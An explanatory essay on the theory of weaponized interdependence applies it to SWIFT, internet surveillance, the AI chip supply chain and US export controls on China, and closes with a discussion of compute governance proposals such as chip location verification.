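# Weaponized interdependence, AI chip export controls and AI chokepoints

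## What is weaponized interdependence, and how does it work?

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over central points in a global economic network to watch or coerce others. The term comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Their article *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), published in *International Security*, developed the theory from the cases of the internet and the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. Others have since applied it to more networks, including the supply chain for AI chips. Economists have also taken up the subject. In an essay that borrows the article's title, Krugman (2026) notes that the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank both made the use of economic strength for political ends a theme of their work that year.

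### The liberal view

Farrell and Newman wrote against the liberal view in international relations, which expects trade and shared institutions to restrain conflict. The best-known statement of that view is *Power and Interdependence*, by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Keohane and Nye accepted that a state is vulnerable if it relies on another for an import it cannot replace, but they thought interdependence mostly makes vulnerability mutual. They argued that although the United States might look like a hub, other hubs were possible, and gaps in the network would fill in over time. Anne-Marie Slaughter went further and pictured the world as a web, with many paths between any two points, where power means working with others more than ruling over them.

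Daniel Drezner gives another reason for the optimism in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), his introduction to a volume he edited with Farrell and Newman. Scholars knew that lopsided networks were possible, but they did not worry much because they assumed the United States would be the one to benefit.

The disagreement is partly about a fact. As global networks grow, do they flatten out or do they centralise?

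### Why networks centralise

A network consists of nodes, which are actors or places such as banks or internet exchanges, and ties, which carry money, information or goods between them. A node's degree is its number of ties. A hub is a node with far more ties than most, and much of the network's traffic or production passes through it.

Farrell and Newman give several reasons why a few nodes gain far more connections than the rest. One is preferential attachment, which means that newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest model, a node's chance of gaining a new tie is proportional to the number it already has, so a node with six ties is three times as likely to attract the next newcomer as a node with two. If it succeeds, the ratio becomes seven to two. Small early leads grow into large ones this way. Network effects also favor large nodes, since a payment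 system or a social network is worth more to each user the more users it has. Learning by doing contributes too, because central nodes see more of what goes on and others connect to them to share in what they learn.

The dominant system then locks in its users. A bank that leaves alone loses its connection to everyone who stays, so even a challenger with a better product has to persuade many users to move at about the same time.

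Firms build hubs to save money or earn monopoly profits, and governments later find them useful, even if nobody planned for that. The hubs cluster in rich industrial countries, above all the United States, which led the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalisation began. Farrell and Newman expect this pattern to resist change over the short to medium term, but to last only while the benefits of staying in a network exceed the costs.

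### A small example

Suppose ten states, A to J, each trade directly with the other nine. The network has 45 ties, nine per state. If A embargoes J, J loses one tie and keeps eight.

Now suppose all this trade has to pass through one clearing house in A. If A's government orders the clearing house to refuse J, J loses all nine of its partners, including the eight that have no quarrel with it. A can also observe all 45 trading relationships, instead of only its own nine as in the first network.

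Weaponized interdependence differs from two older ideas of economic power. One is market size. If A buys half of J's exports in the first network, an embargo will hurt, but J can still sell to the other eight. The second is bilateral dependence, an idea that goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman. As *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) summarizes his argument, a country is more dependent on a trade relation the harder it would be to find other buyers and sellers if that relation ended. If A is J's only source of some medicine, J is in trouble until it finds another. With the clearing house, A's power comes from J's trade with everyone else, so A need not trade with J at all. Drezner concludes that a state can escape dependence on one partner more easily than dependence on a whole network, because it has more alternatives.

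A's power depends on there being no second clearing house. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) states roughly that a foreign power has a chokepoint if it controls the only conduit for a vital flow, but that nobody has one if the target can choose among several conduits. If there were two clearing houses in two countries, A would regain its power only if both governments agreed to refuse J. Network power and bilateral dependence are also hard to separate when one firm supplies the whole world with some good, because every buyer then depends directly on that firm, which is also a hub.

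### Two effects and two conditions

A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman took the name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to coerce others by limiting or denying their access to the hub.

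The idea of using economic networks to monitor rivals or cut them off is older than the theory of weaponized interdependence. Before the First World War, London was the centre of trade, finance and insurance, so British planners had an unusually good view of where strategic goods were going. Britain also had a near monopoly of the communications that trade relied on, and it drew up plans to use this against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

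To exploit a central network, a state needs physical or legal authority over its hubs, and domestic institutions (laws, agencies and norms) that can use that authority. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. European privacy law, for example, limits the data that internet providers may keep, which makes it harder for European governments to exploit the panopticon effect at home. In finance, the United States has the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. For goods, the usual instrument is the export control, a legal rule that forbids supplying certain goods, software or technology to certain foreign buyers or uses, or requires a licence to do so. Export controls on AI chips are a way to limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

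Based on the two conditions, Farrell and Newman expected that the United States and its European allies would be able to watch others and exclude them from financial messaging, provided the two sides agreed. On the internet, they expected that the United States would be able to watch others even without its allies' consent, but would not be able to exclude them.

### SWIFT

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. In the early 1970s banks still sent these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was building its own system. Its rivals did not want to depend on that system, and their effort to avoid it produced another hub, SWIFT. According to SWIFT's *Our story*, 239 banks from 15 countries founded the cooperative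 in 1973, and 518 institutions in 22 countries were using it when it went live in 1977. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly position and had to open its membership more widely, which drew in still more banks. Farrell and Newman count about 11,000 institutions and more than 6.5 billion messages a year by 2016.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its data. SWIFT refused, and kept refusing through the 1990s with help from inside the American government. Farrell told Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that the Treasury at the time saw protecting the financial system from the American security agencies as part of its job.

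After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury reversed itself and began to issue subpoenas, which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. This before-and-after comparison is probably the best evidence in the case, because the network barely changed between 2000 and 2002. The panopticon effect followed once the Treasury was willing to use it.

A later episode shows the effect of the other condition on its own. At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing some of the data on American servers and kept them in the European Union. Subpoenas were no longer enough to obtain them, and Washington had to negotiate an agreement with the EU, which took effect in August 2010, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Fact Sheet* (2019). Europe had its own reasons to agree. The programme produced an average of 1,631 leads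 a month in the three years to November 2021, and almost half of all leads went to European authorities, according to the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022).

SWIFT cut off Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions had been using it in 2010. In January 2012 the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran publicly accused SWIFT of helping the regime, and in February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the EU, which was under American pressure and had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift (2012) called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" and carried it out on 17 March. Regaining access became one of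 Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations, and many of the banks returned in January 2016 after the deal. This shows that the ban mattered to Iran, but not how much it achieved, since other sanctions were hurting Iran at the same time.

The theory does well up to this point because the United States and the EU acted together, but in 2018 they split over Iran. President Trump left the nuclear deal in May, and the Treasury warned SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks by 4 November or face sanctions, according to a policy memo by FDD (2018), a Washington think tank. The EU tried to forbid compliance through its blocking statute, a law against obeying certain foreign sanctions. SWIFT suspended some of the banks anyway, citing only the stability and integrity of the financial system, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

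This doesn't fit the expectation well. Farrell and Newman had written that Washington and its allies could use the chokepoint as long as they agreed, and that the United States might struggle to act alone against concerted European opposition. The United States did act alone, and it got at least part of what it wanted. The theory can accommodate this if jurisdiction is defined loosely enough to include the ability to threaten a foreign company and its directors with sanctions. That definition may well be right, but it makes the condition harder to check in advance.

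Swift's later disconnections look more like the one in 2012. It disconnected designated Russian and Belarusian banks in 2022 and more Russian banks in 2025, each time under EU regulations. It describes the 2018 suspension as an isolated event.

### The internet

The internet has become centralised, although engineers designed it without a centre so that data could take another route if one failed. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off the Egyptian coast and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Internet exchanges, a handful of large platforms and cloud companies' data centres are also hubs, and many of them are in the United States. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through Northern Virginia. Their source is a local magazine, so the figure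 may be unreliable, but the other evidence of centralisation doesn't depend on it.

The United States used this extensively for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel technology companies to hand over records on people outside the country. In "upstream" collection, telecommunications firms such as AT&T helped the National Security Agency (NSA) copy data in bulk from the internet's main lines. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, called it "a home game for us". European allies objected when Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013, but they also relied on the intelligence Washington shared.

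The United States did not use the same hubs to cut countries off. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to missing institutions. American policy since the 1990s had left internet firms to regulate themselves, and the government had far less power to make them exclude others than it had over banks. They also say that successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. Either reason could explain the outcome, so the outcome alone cannot establish whether the United States was unable or unwilling to cut countries off. However, American sanctions did apply to technology companies, and the government wrote exceptions so that these firms could support openness in places like Iran. This favours unwillingness, because it means the government had at least some power to exclude.

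### How far two cases go

Farrell and Newman call their case studies a "plausibility probe", a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves fuller testing. The cases succeed as a probe, but the claim in the article's summary that they confirm the framework's expectations seems too strong.

The main weakness in the evidence is that the shape of the network hardly varies, since both networks are highly centralised and favour the United States. Jurisdiction and institutions do differ between the cases, and over time within SWIFT, and the results mostly vary with them. Yet the claim that network shape matters is what sets the theory apart from older ones. To support it, the article relies on the counterfactual that Iran could have turned to other financial partners if there had been no hub. The ten-state example shows why this is very plausible, but it has not been observed. A sharper test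 would compare a centralised network with a dispersed one to see whether coercion fails in the second. For supply chains and dollar clearing, Farrell and Newman claimed only anecdotal support in 2019.

Farrell and Newman said their theory should not apply everywhere. Some sectors are not very international, and some markets have no suitable hub. Their main example was oil, which has too many buyers and sellers for any single point of control. States that are less integrated into the world economy also give away less information, and they suffer less from exclusion the closer they come to self-sufficiency.

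Events in 2026 challenged that last limit. In early March, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz in response to the war that the United States and Israel had launched against it. The closure held back exports equal to about a fifth of the world's oil consumption, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *The Iran War and the End of the US-Gulf Oil-for-Security Deal*. Daily traffic fell from around 150 ships to fewer than 20, and the price of Brent crude climbed toward $120 a barrel. So a market with many sellers can still depend on a narrow route. The 2019 article had touched on this complication in a footnote.

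Still, Hormuz worked differently from SWIFT. Iran controlled the strait by force, not through legal authority over a company. An oil shortage raises the price for every buyer, whereas SWIFT could cut off specific banks and keep serving everyone else. Iran's own oil revenue also depended on the strait it had closed, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *Lessons from the Strait of Hormuz crisis* points out. The limit on oil seems to apply to the market as a whole, but not to the routes that supply it.

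### Later refinements and criticisms

Drezner defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. This is broader than the original definition because the actor need not be a state. It is also stricter, because the advantage must come from a position in a network. Drezner worries that commentators now call almost anything weaponized, and that officials who see the threat everywhere will needlessly damage relations with China.

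The chapters of the 2021 volume found little successful use of weaponized interdependence in energy and transport. Drezner suggests that states were too visibly involved in those networks, which made potential members wary of joining. SWIFT and the internet grew under private or non-profit management, and for years nobody, including the American government, seems to have grasped that they could be used for coercion. If he is right, hubs form more easily when people overlook their coercive potential, and new ones would be harder to build once that potential is widely understood.

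Another criticism, from *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), is that the framework explains why hub states have leverage but treats a target's response as a matter of network position and leaves out the target's internal politics. This is a little unfair, because Farrell and Newman do expect a rival's institutions to shape how it fights back, though they say much less about when a target will give in.

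Drezner thinks the theory changes less than it appears to about whether coercion works. Control of a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, because a state needs fewer allies, rivals cannot quickly build a substitute, and the state gives up so little that it may coerce even its friends. But whether a target concedes still depends on much the same things as before, such as clear demands and low expectations of future conflict. The first Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had won no concessions when Drezner wrote, though its secondary sanctions, which punish foreign firms for dealing with the target, did work on European allies. The events of 2018 fit that pattern well. Washington took six months to get SWIFT, a Belgian company, to comply despite the EU's efforts to prevent it, while Iran, the actual target, did not give way.

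## Do AI chips fit the theory, and has cutting off supply worked?

AI chips are a harder case for the theory than bank messaging, where the chokepoint is a single organisation, SWIFT. A chip passes through several industries on its way to a data centre, and different governments have authority over the chokepoints. The United States hosts only some of them.

### From design software to finished chip

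Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation software. Three suppliers dominate the market for this software: Synopsys, Cadence and the former Mentor Graphics, now an American-based arm of Siemens. The US government can restrict exports from all three.

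Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips that other firms design. TSMC does most of the work in Taiwan and under Taiwanese law. It builds up the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan make many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect those layers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the patterns. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory next to it, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

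ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they can print finer lines. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. ASML took decades to make this work, while its Japanese rivals dropped out, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in the company to help pay for the research. ASML became a hub much as Farrell and Newman would expect, for commercial reasons and by building up expertise that a latecomer cannot easily reproduce.

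But the hub is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government decides on export licences. The United States has a partial claim, because American laboratories did some of the early research and ASML makes the light source in San Diego. Washington urged the Dutch not to license EUV sales to China. The machines have been off limits to Chinese buyers since 2019, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026).

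### Four networks instead of one

The United States managed to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from chips made in other countries, despite having a small share of the trade in finished chips. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, calculate that the United States took part in only 13 percent of that trade in 2019, against 53 percent for China. (Each trade counts for both buyer and seller, so the shares of all countries add up to more than 100 percent.) American power over the industry must therefore come from more than trade in finished chips.

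Beaumier and Cartwright explain this by dividing the industry into four connected networks: design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. A state that is central in one network can threaten the leading states in another and so control access to that second network as well. They call this cross-network weaponization.

For the three networks of traded goods, they used 2019 data on trade between pairs of countries. For designs, which trade statistics capture poorly, they counted citations between semiconductor patents from 1956 to 2019. They screened out trivial patents by keeping only those filed in all three of Europe, the United States and Japan. They then calculated each country's strength centrality, $S_i = \sum_j x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of country *i*'s ties with country *j*. A country that exports $30 billion of chips to one partner and $10 billion to another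 has an export score of $40 billion.

The United States was far ahead in design, with roughly three times as many citations as Japan, which came second. China was marginal. China produced 64 percent of the world's silicon, but most of this was low-grade, and the country imported purified silicon, chiefly from South Korea and Germany. Japan, the United States and the Netherlands were the main exporters of production equipment and supplied 74 percent of Taiwan's equipment imports. Taiwan and South Korea led exports of assembled chips. China was the third-largest exporter of these chips and by far the largest importer, because so much of the world's electronics is assembled there.

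These scores measure the size of a country's trade or the number of its citations. They don't measure how easily a buyer could switch to another supplier, which decides whether coercion works. Beaumier and Cartwright therefore compare two actual attempts at coercion. Their comparison comes close to testing a dispersed network against a centralised one, which was not possible with the cases of SWIFT and the internet.

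In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations, apparently in retaliation for Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. Japanese firms then needed a separate licence, which could take 90 days, for each shipment of three chemicals used in chipmaking. Japan reportedly made about 70 percent of the world's chip-grade hydrogen fluoride and 90 percent of the other two, fluorinated polyimide and photoresists, but the restrictions still failed. Japan had been buying its raw hydrogen fluoride from China, so Korean firms could do the same and purify it at home. They found photoresists in Belgium, and some Japanese suppliers moved production abroad to get around the rule. By 2021 South Korea's chip exports were almost back to their 2018 peak.

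The American action against Huawei also began badly. In 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. Huawei went on buying chips from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea, and American chipmakers complained that they were the ones losing business.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

In August 2020 the department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for Huawei, and no American firm takes part in the sale. If TSMC used American software or tools, US law treats the chip as their "direct product", and TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. TSMC could refuse to comply, but to keep one customer it would risk losing the software, spare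 parts and new machines that all its other business depends on.

The rule hurt Huawei badly. The company's chairman put the cost at as much as $30 billion a year, and Huawei fell from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five.

The Huawei case is good evidence for the theory, since the legal rule changed between 2019 and 2020 while the target and the network hardly did. It also resembles the American threat against SWIFT in 2018, because Washington got its way both times through a foreign company that had too much to lose by refusing. The contrast with Japan is weaker evidence, because Japan only slowed shipments and purifying a chemical is much easier than making an advanced chip.

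The rule's effect may also not have come from American control of design in particular. The rule covered American production equipment as well as software, and a foundry cut off from Applied Materials' equipment would be in as much trouble as one cut off from Synopsys's software. Beaumier and Cartwright describe the American position outside design as marginal, but in their own figures, the United States is among the three most central exporters of equipment. Their broader claim, that control over inputs gives power over finished chips, doesn't depend on design being the decisive input.

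Some officials were delighted with the results, including one quoted in Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) who called weaponized interdependence a "beautiful thing". Farrell and Newman replied that they had meant to expose a danger. In their 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, they wrote that the United States was finding out what it is like to have interdependence used against it.

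### From Huawei to the whole of China

In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the approach from one company to China as a whole, restricting sales of advanced chips for AI and supercomputing and of the American equipment, software and components needed to make them. A ban on chips alone would have left China free to buy the tools and make its own. Nvidia responded with slower chips for the Chinese market, and the US government has tightened and loosened the limits several times since.

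As of December 2026, an American company with a licence can sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. Until January, the Commerce Department's default was to refuse such licences. It now reviews them case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This applies only to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, according to a legal note on JD Supra. That measure is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, which is over the limit.

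The licences require an independent American laboratory to test the chips, and they limit sales to China to half of the volume sold in the United States. There is also a 25 percent tariff. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026), so a chip from Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China.

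A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It limits remote access to chips in foreign data centres and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also makes it harder for a foundry to show that a chip it makes for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

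As of April 2026, ASML could still legally sell DUV lithography machines to most Chinese chip factories, though the MATCH Act, a bill introduced that month, proposed a countrywide ban. Esposito and Sergi report that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024.

The permission to sell H200s to China has led to only modest sales. Nvidia shipped the first ones in August but forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). It sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation there in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). Beijing had reportedly indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. So some of China's shortage in late 2026 is probably due to its own government's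 choice rather than American controls.

### Which links are true chokepoints?

Edward Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, argues that governments often mistake a strong market position for a chokepoint. He proposes three tests. First, one country or a group of close allies must hold a near monopoly, which in his examples means close to 90 percent of the market. Second, buyers must have no substitute in the short term. Third, the country or group must be able to do a lot of harm to others without doing much to itself. Japan's photoresists would have passed the first test but failed the second, because buyers could find substitutes.

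Fishman counts AI chips as a chokepoint because Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market. The same tests give mixed results for the rest of the supply chain.

| Link | Near monopoly | No quick substitute | Little self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Pass (over 95 percent American) | Probable pass for advanced chips | Pass |
| EUV lithography | Pass, if the Dutch agree | Pass, though costly workarounds exist | Pass |
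| DUV lithography | Pass, if the Dutch and Japanese agree | Probable pass for advanced chips | Doubtful |
| Advanced fabrication | Pass, if Taiwan and South Korea agree | Partial fail | Pass only for selective refusals |
| AI chips | Pass | Partial fail | Doubtful |

The United States controls design software more directly than any other link in the chip supply chain. But installed copies can keep working for a while, so a cut-off would take time to have its full effect.

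EUV lithography is probably the strongest chokepoint. An EUV machine is far too big to smuggle and needs regular servicing by ASML. The workaround is to expose the same layer several times with a DUV machine, which adds steps and errors. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has made 7-nanometre chips this way and reportedly 5-nanometre ones, though few of the 5-nanometre chips work and they are expensive. (These figures are names for generations of chips, and smaller numbers are newer.) A ban on DUV machines would threaten that workaround, but ASML and its Japanese competitors, which aren't the ones asking for a ban, would lose a lot of business.

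Fabrication passes the self-harm test only because the United States can pick its targets. If TSMC refuses one Chinese customer, that customer suffers and TSMC sells the capacity to someone else. It would hurt American companies at least as much as Chinese ones if TSMC stopped making chips altogether, since Nvidia depends on TSMC.

Chips are the hardest part of the supply chain to control. They are small and valuable, which makes them attractive to smuggle, and Chinese buyers can also turn to weaker domestic ones. Giving up the sales is also costly. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

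### Has denial worked?

Fishman says economic pressure can be meant to shame a target, deny it something, or coerce it into changing its policies. The chip controls are mainly meant to deny China computing power. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The sanctions on Iran could succeed only if Iran made concessions, but the chip controls can succeed without any from Beijing, as long as they leave China with less computing power and weaker AI than it would otherwise have had.

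The evidence is fairly clear that China is short of computing power. According to Sam Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. This leaves out Huawei's older chips and those from other Chinese makers, but China would have to produce them on a very large scale to close the gap. Chinese companies also reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, which is hard to explain if they had enough good chips at home.

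Domestic supply is improving from this low base. China has made progress in high-bandwidth memory, and the startup Zhipu AI has trained a model on Chinese chips. But Bresnick judges that China lags in chip design and has not reduced its dependence on foreign firms for advanced lithography.

Smuggling makes the real shortage smaller than it appears from production figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a second-hand summary. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. If this is roughly right, smuggled chips may have added more computing power than a year's output of Huawei's newest chips. But nobody can count smuggled goods directly, so the estimate is less reliable than sales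 figures.

The controls look much less effective when judged by China's best models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which is a small gap if the aim was a large lead. The comparison leaves out models that the leading labs have not released, so the true gap between the countries could be larger.

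Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI, because developers can also improve models through better algorithms and designs, and through cheaper ways of running them. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic training data, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

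Chips are not the only thing that matters, but the objection is weaker than it seems because better algorithms make chips more productive for everyone who has them. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model. A lab with ten times as many chips as its rival can still run ten times as many experiments, or train a much larger model. To make up the difference, the smaller lab would need better methods than its rival and would have to keep them secret, which is difficult for a company that publishes its models. DeepSeek is also an imperfect example, because it trained its well-known model on Nvidia chips.

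Compute also limits how widely a country can use AI once it has a good model, because every answer takes chip time. Two countries with equally good models could serve very different numbers of users. According to Bresnick, Chinese officials have told AI labs to run their models on domestic chips while considering H200s for advanced research. This is partly industrial policy, but one would also expect it from a country that has to ration its best hardware. However, Bresnick notes that several military applications, particularly in computer vision, don't need advanced chips.

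Nobody can measure how good Chinese AI would be without the controls. The three-month lag is the combined result of the controls, smuggling, chips rented abroad, Chinese engineering and whatever Chinese labs learned from American ones. Without the controls, the lag might have been the same, or China might be ahead. Free trade might not have removed all of China's chip shortage either, since Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2019. There is good evidence that the controls have reduced China's computing power. They have plausibly held back its best models too, but nobody knows by how much.

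Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic, and how long they delay China seems to depend on which link in the supply chain they target. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and three years later it was selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. The block on EUV machines has been in place since 2019, and China's chipmakers are still working around it.

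## How does the theory bear on governing AI through compute?

American export controls use the chip supply chain against particular countries. Governments could also use it to regulate AI developers in general, including domestic ones. Researchers call this compute governance, which means regulating AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute.

### The case for governing compute

Most later proposals build on an argument that Sastry, Heim and colleagues made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They credit Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute comes from physical machines, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why this makes it easier to govern. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model often takes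 thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply chips. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. The fourth reason is that a few companies dominate key steps of the supply chain.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems get built, and enforce rules against reckless development. Their examples range from an international chip registry to a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. The co-authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

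The four properties fit the theory of weaponized interdependence well. Concentrated supply creates hubs, detecting and counting chips is a panopticon effect, and refusing to supply them is a chokepoint effect. This comparison is an interpretation, since Sastry and colleagues don't use these terms when they summarise their argument. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) explicitly applies the theory to cloud computing, in which companies rent out computing power from large data centres. It points out that the American and Chinese governments could obtain data from their own cloud companies or order them to refuse service.

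The panopticon effect is also weaker for chips than for payments. SWIFT handles every payment message sent over its network, but Nvidia and TSMC mostly learn about a chip when they sell it. The chip then runs for years, and its owner can resell it or rent it out. A cloud company is more like SWIFT, because its customers' work runs on its machines and it has to measure their use to bill them.

Detectability has limits too. If the SemiAnalysis estimate defended in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) is right, the smuggled Nvidia chips in China would need more power than a typical nuclear reactor produces. A data centre is hard to hide, but its owner can hide which chips are inside and how they got there. Three recent American measures would extend the government's ability to monitor or control chips beyond the first sale.

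### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could have bought chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with exceptions for companies that met security conditions.

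*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the stated aim as giving access to destinations willing to accept those conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would have closely monitored where the chips went, who used them and for what, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The rule would therefore have used the chokepoint effect to create a panopticon effect, because buyers in the middle tier who wanted more chips would have had to let Washington see more of what they did with them.

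The rule took effect on publication, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Industry and allied governments protested, and two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The government formally rescinded it in November 2026. The episode therefore provides no evidence on whether such a system would work, but it resembles the internet case, in which the United States had at least some power to exclude others and chose not to use it.

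Some of the underlying authority remains. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster notes. In May 2026 the bureau also confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country need a licence for these chips wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying them through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

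### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to reveal where chips go after export. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department would need to choose only one of several mechanisms, which include site inspections and location signals. She also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for, rather than random ones.

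The strictest option uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. If the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip registered in Singapore but smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and replies from another machine, and it does not show what the chip is doing.

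The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word.

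The bill is one of three chip bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed it as of 3 December 2026. That day, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a package of chip restrictions, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

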